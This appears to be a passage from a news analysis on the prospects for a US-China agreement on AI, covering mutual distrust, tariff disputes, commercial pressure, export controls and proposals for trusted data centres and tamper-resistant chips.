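Chan, who wants the two governments to cooperate against terrorists, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. Events in 2026 support his view. Even the incident channel is vague, and Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same report, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

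Sceptics can also point to how little the two governments trust each other. Less than a week after returning from Shenzhen, Trump proposed new 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods and threatened to double them if trade talks failed, according to HK01. Because trade officials prepare the AI dialogue, a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could easily delay it. Supporters can cite Nixon's example in reply. Bessent too sees no contradiction between competing and agreeing on some rules, though he was defending human control of weapons, which does not reduce America's lead.

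Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle than distrust. Trump told a reporter that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A joint limit would keep each company from losing customers to a faster competitor. But investors in both countries have paid for rapid growth, and a limit that slowed frontier development would disappoint them.

The strongest objection to an equal slowdown is that China has little reason to accept it without something in return. China would stay several months behind, open its data centres to foreigners and remain short of chips. The obvious concession would be to loosen export controls, but that would give China more computing power to cheat with and shorten the American lead if the deal collapsed. Amodei wants Congress to tighten the controls instead. He may believe that a longer lead would make Beijing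 more willing to negotiate, as Anthropic's first scenario for 2028 suggests. But Beijing could equally conclude that America wants to slow only China.

Supporters make a good case that it is not too early to start work on trusted data centres and tamper-resistant processors. These would take years to build, whereas a serious accident could change both governments' minds within weeks, as the Cuban missile crisis helped to do with nuclear weapons. Paying for the work now would not commit either country to slowing down.
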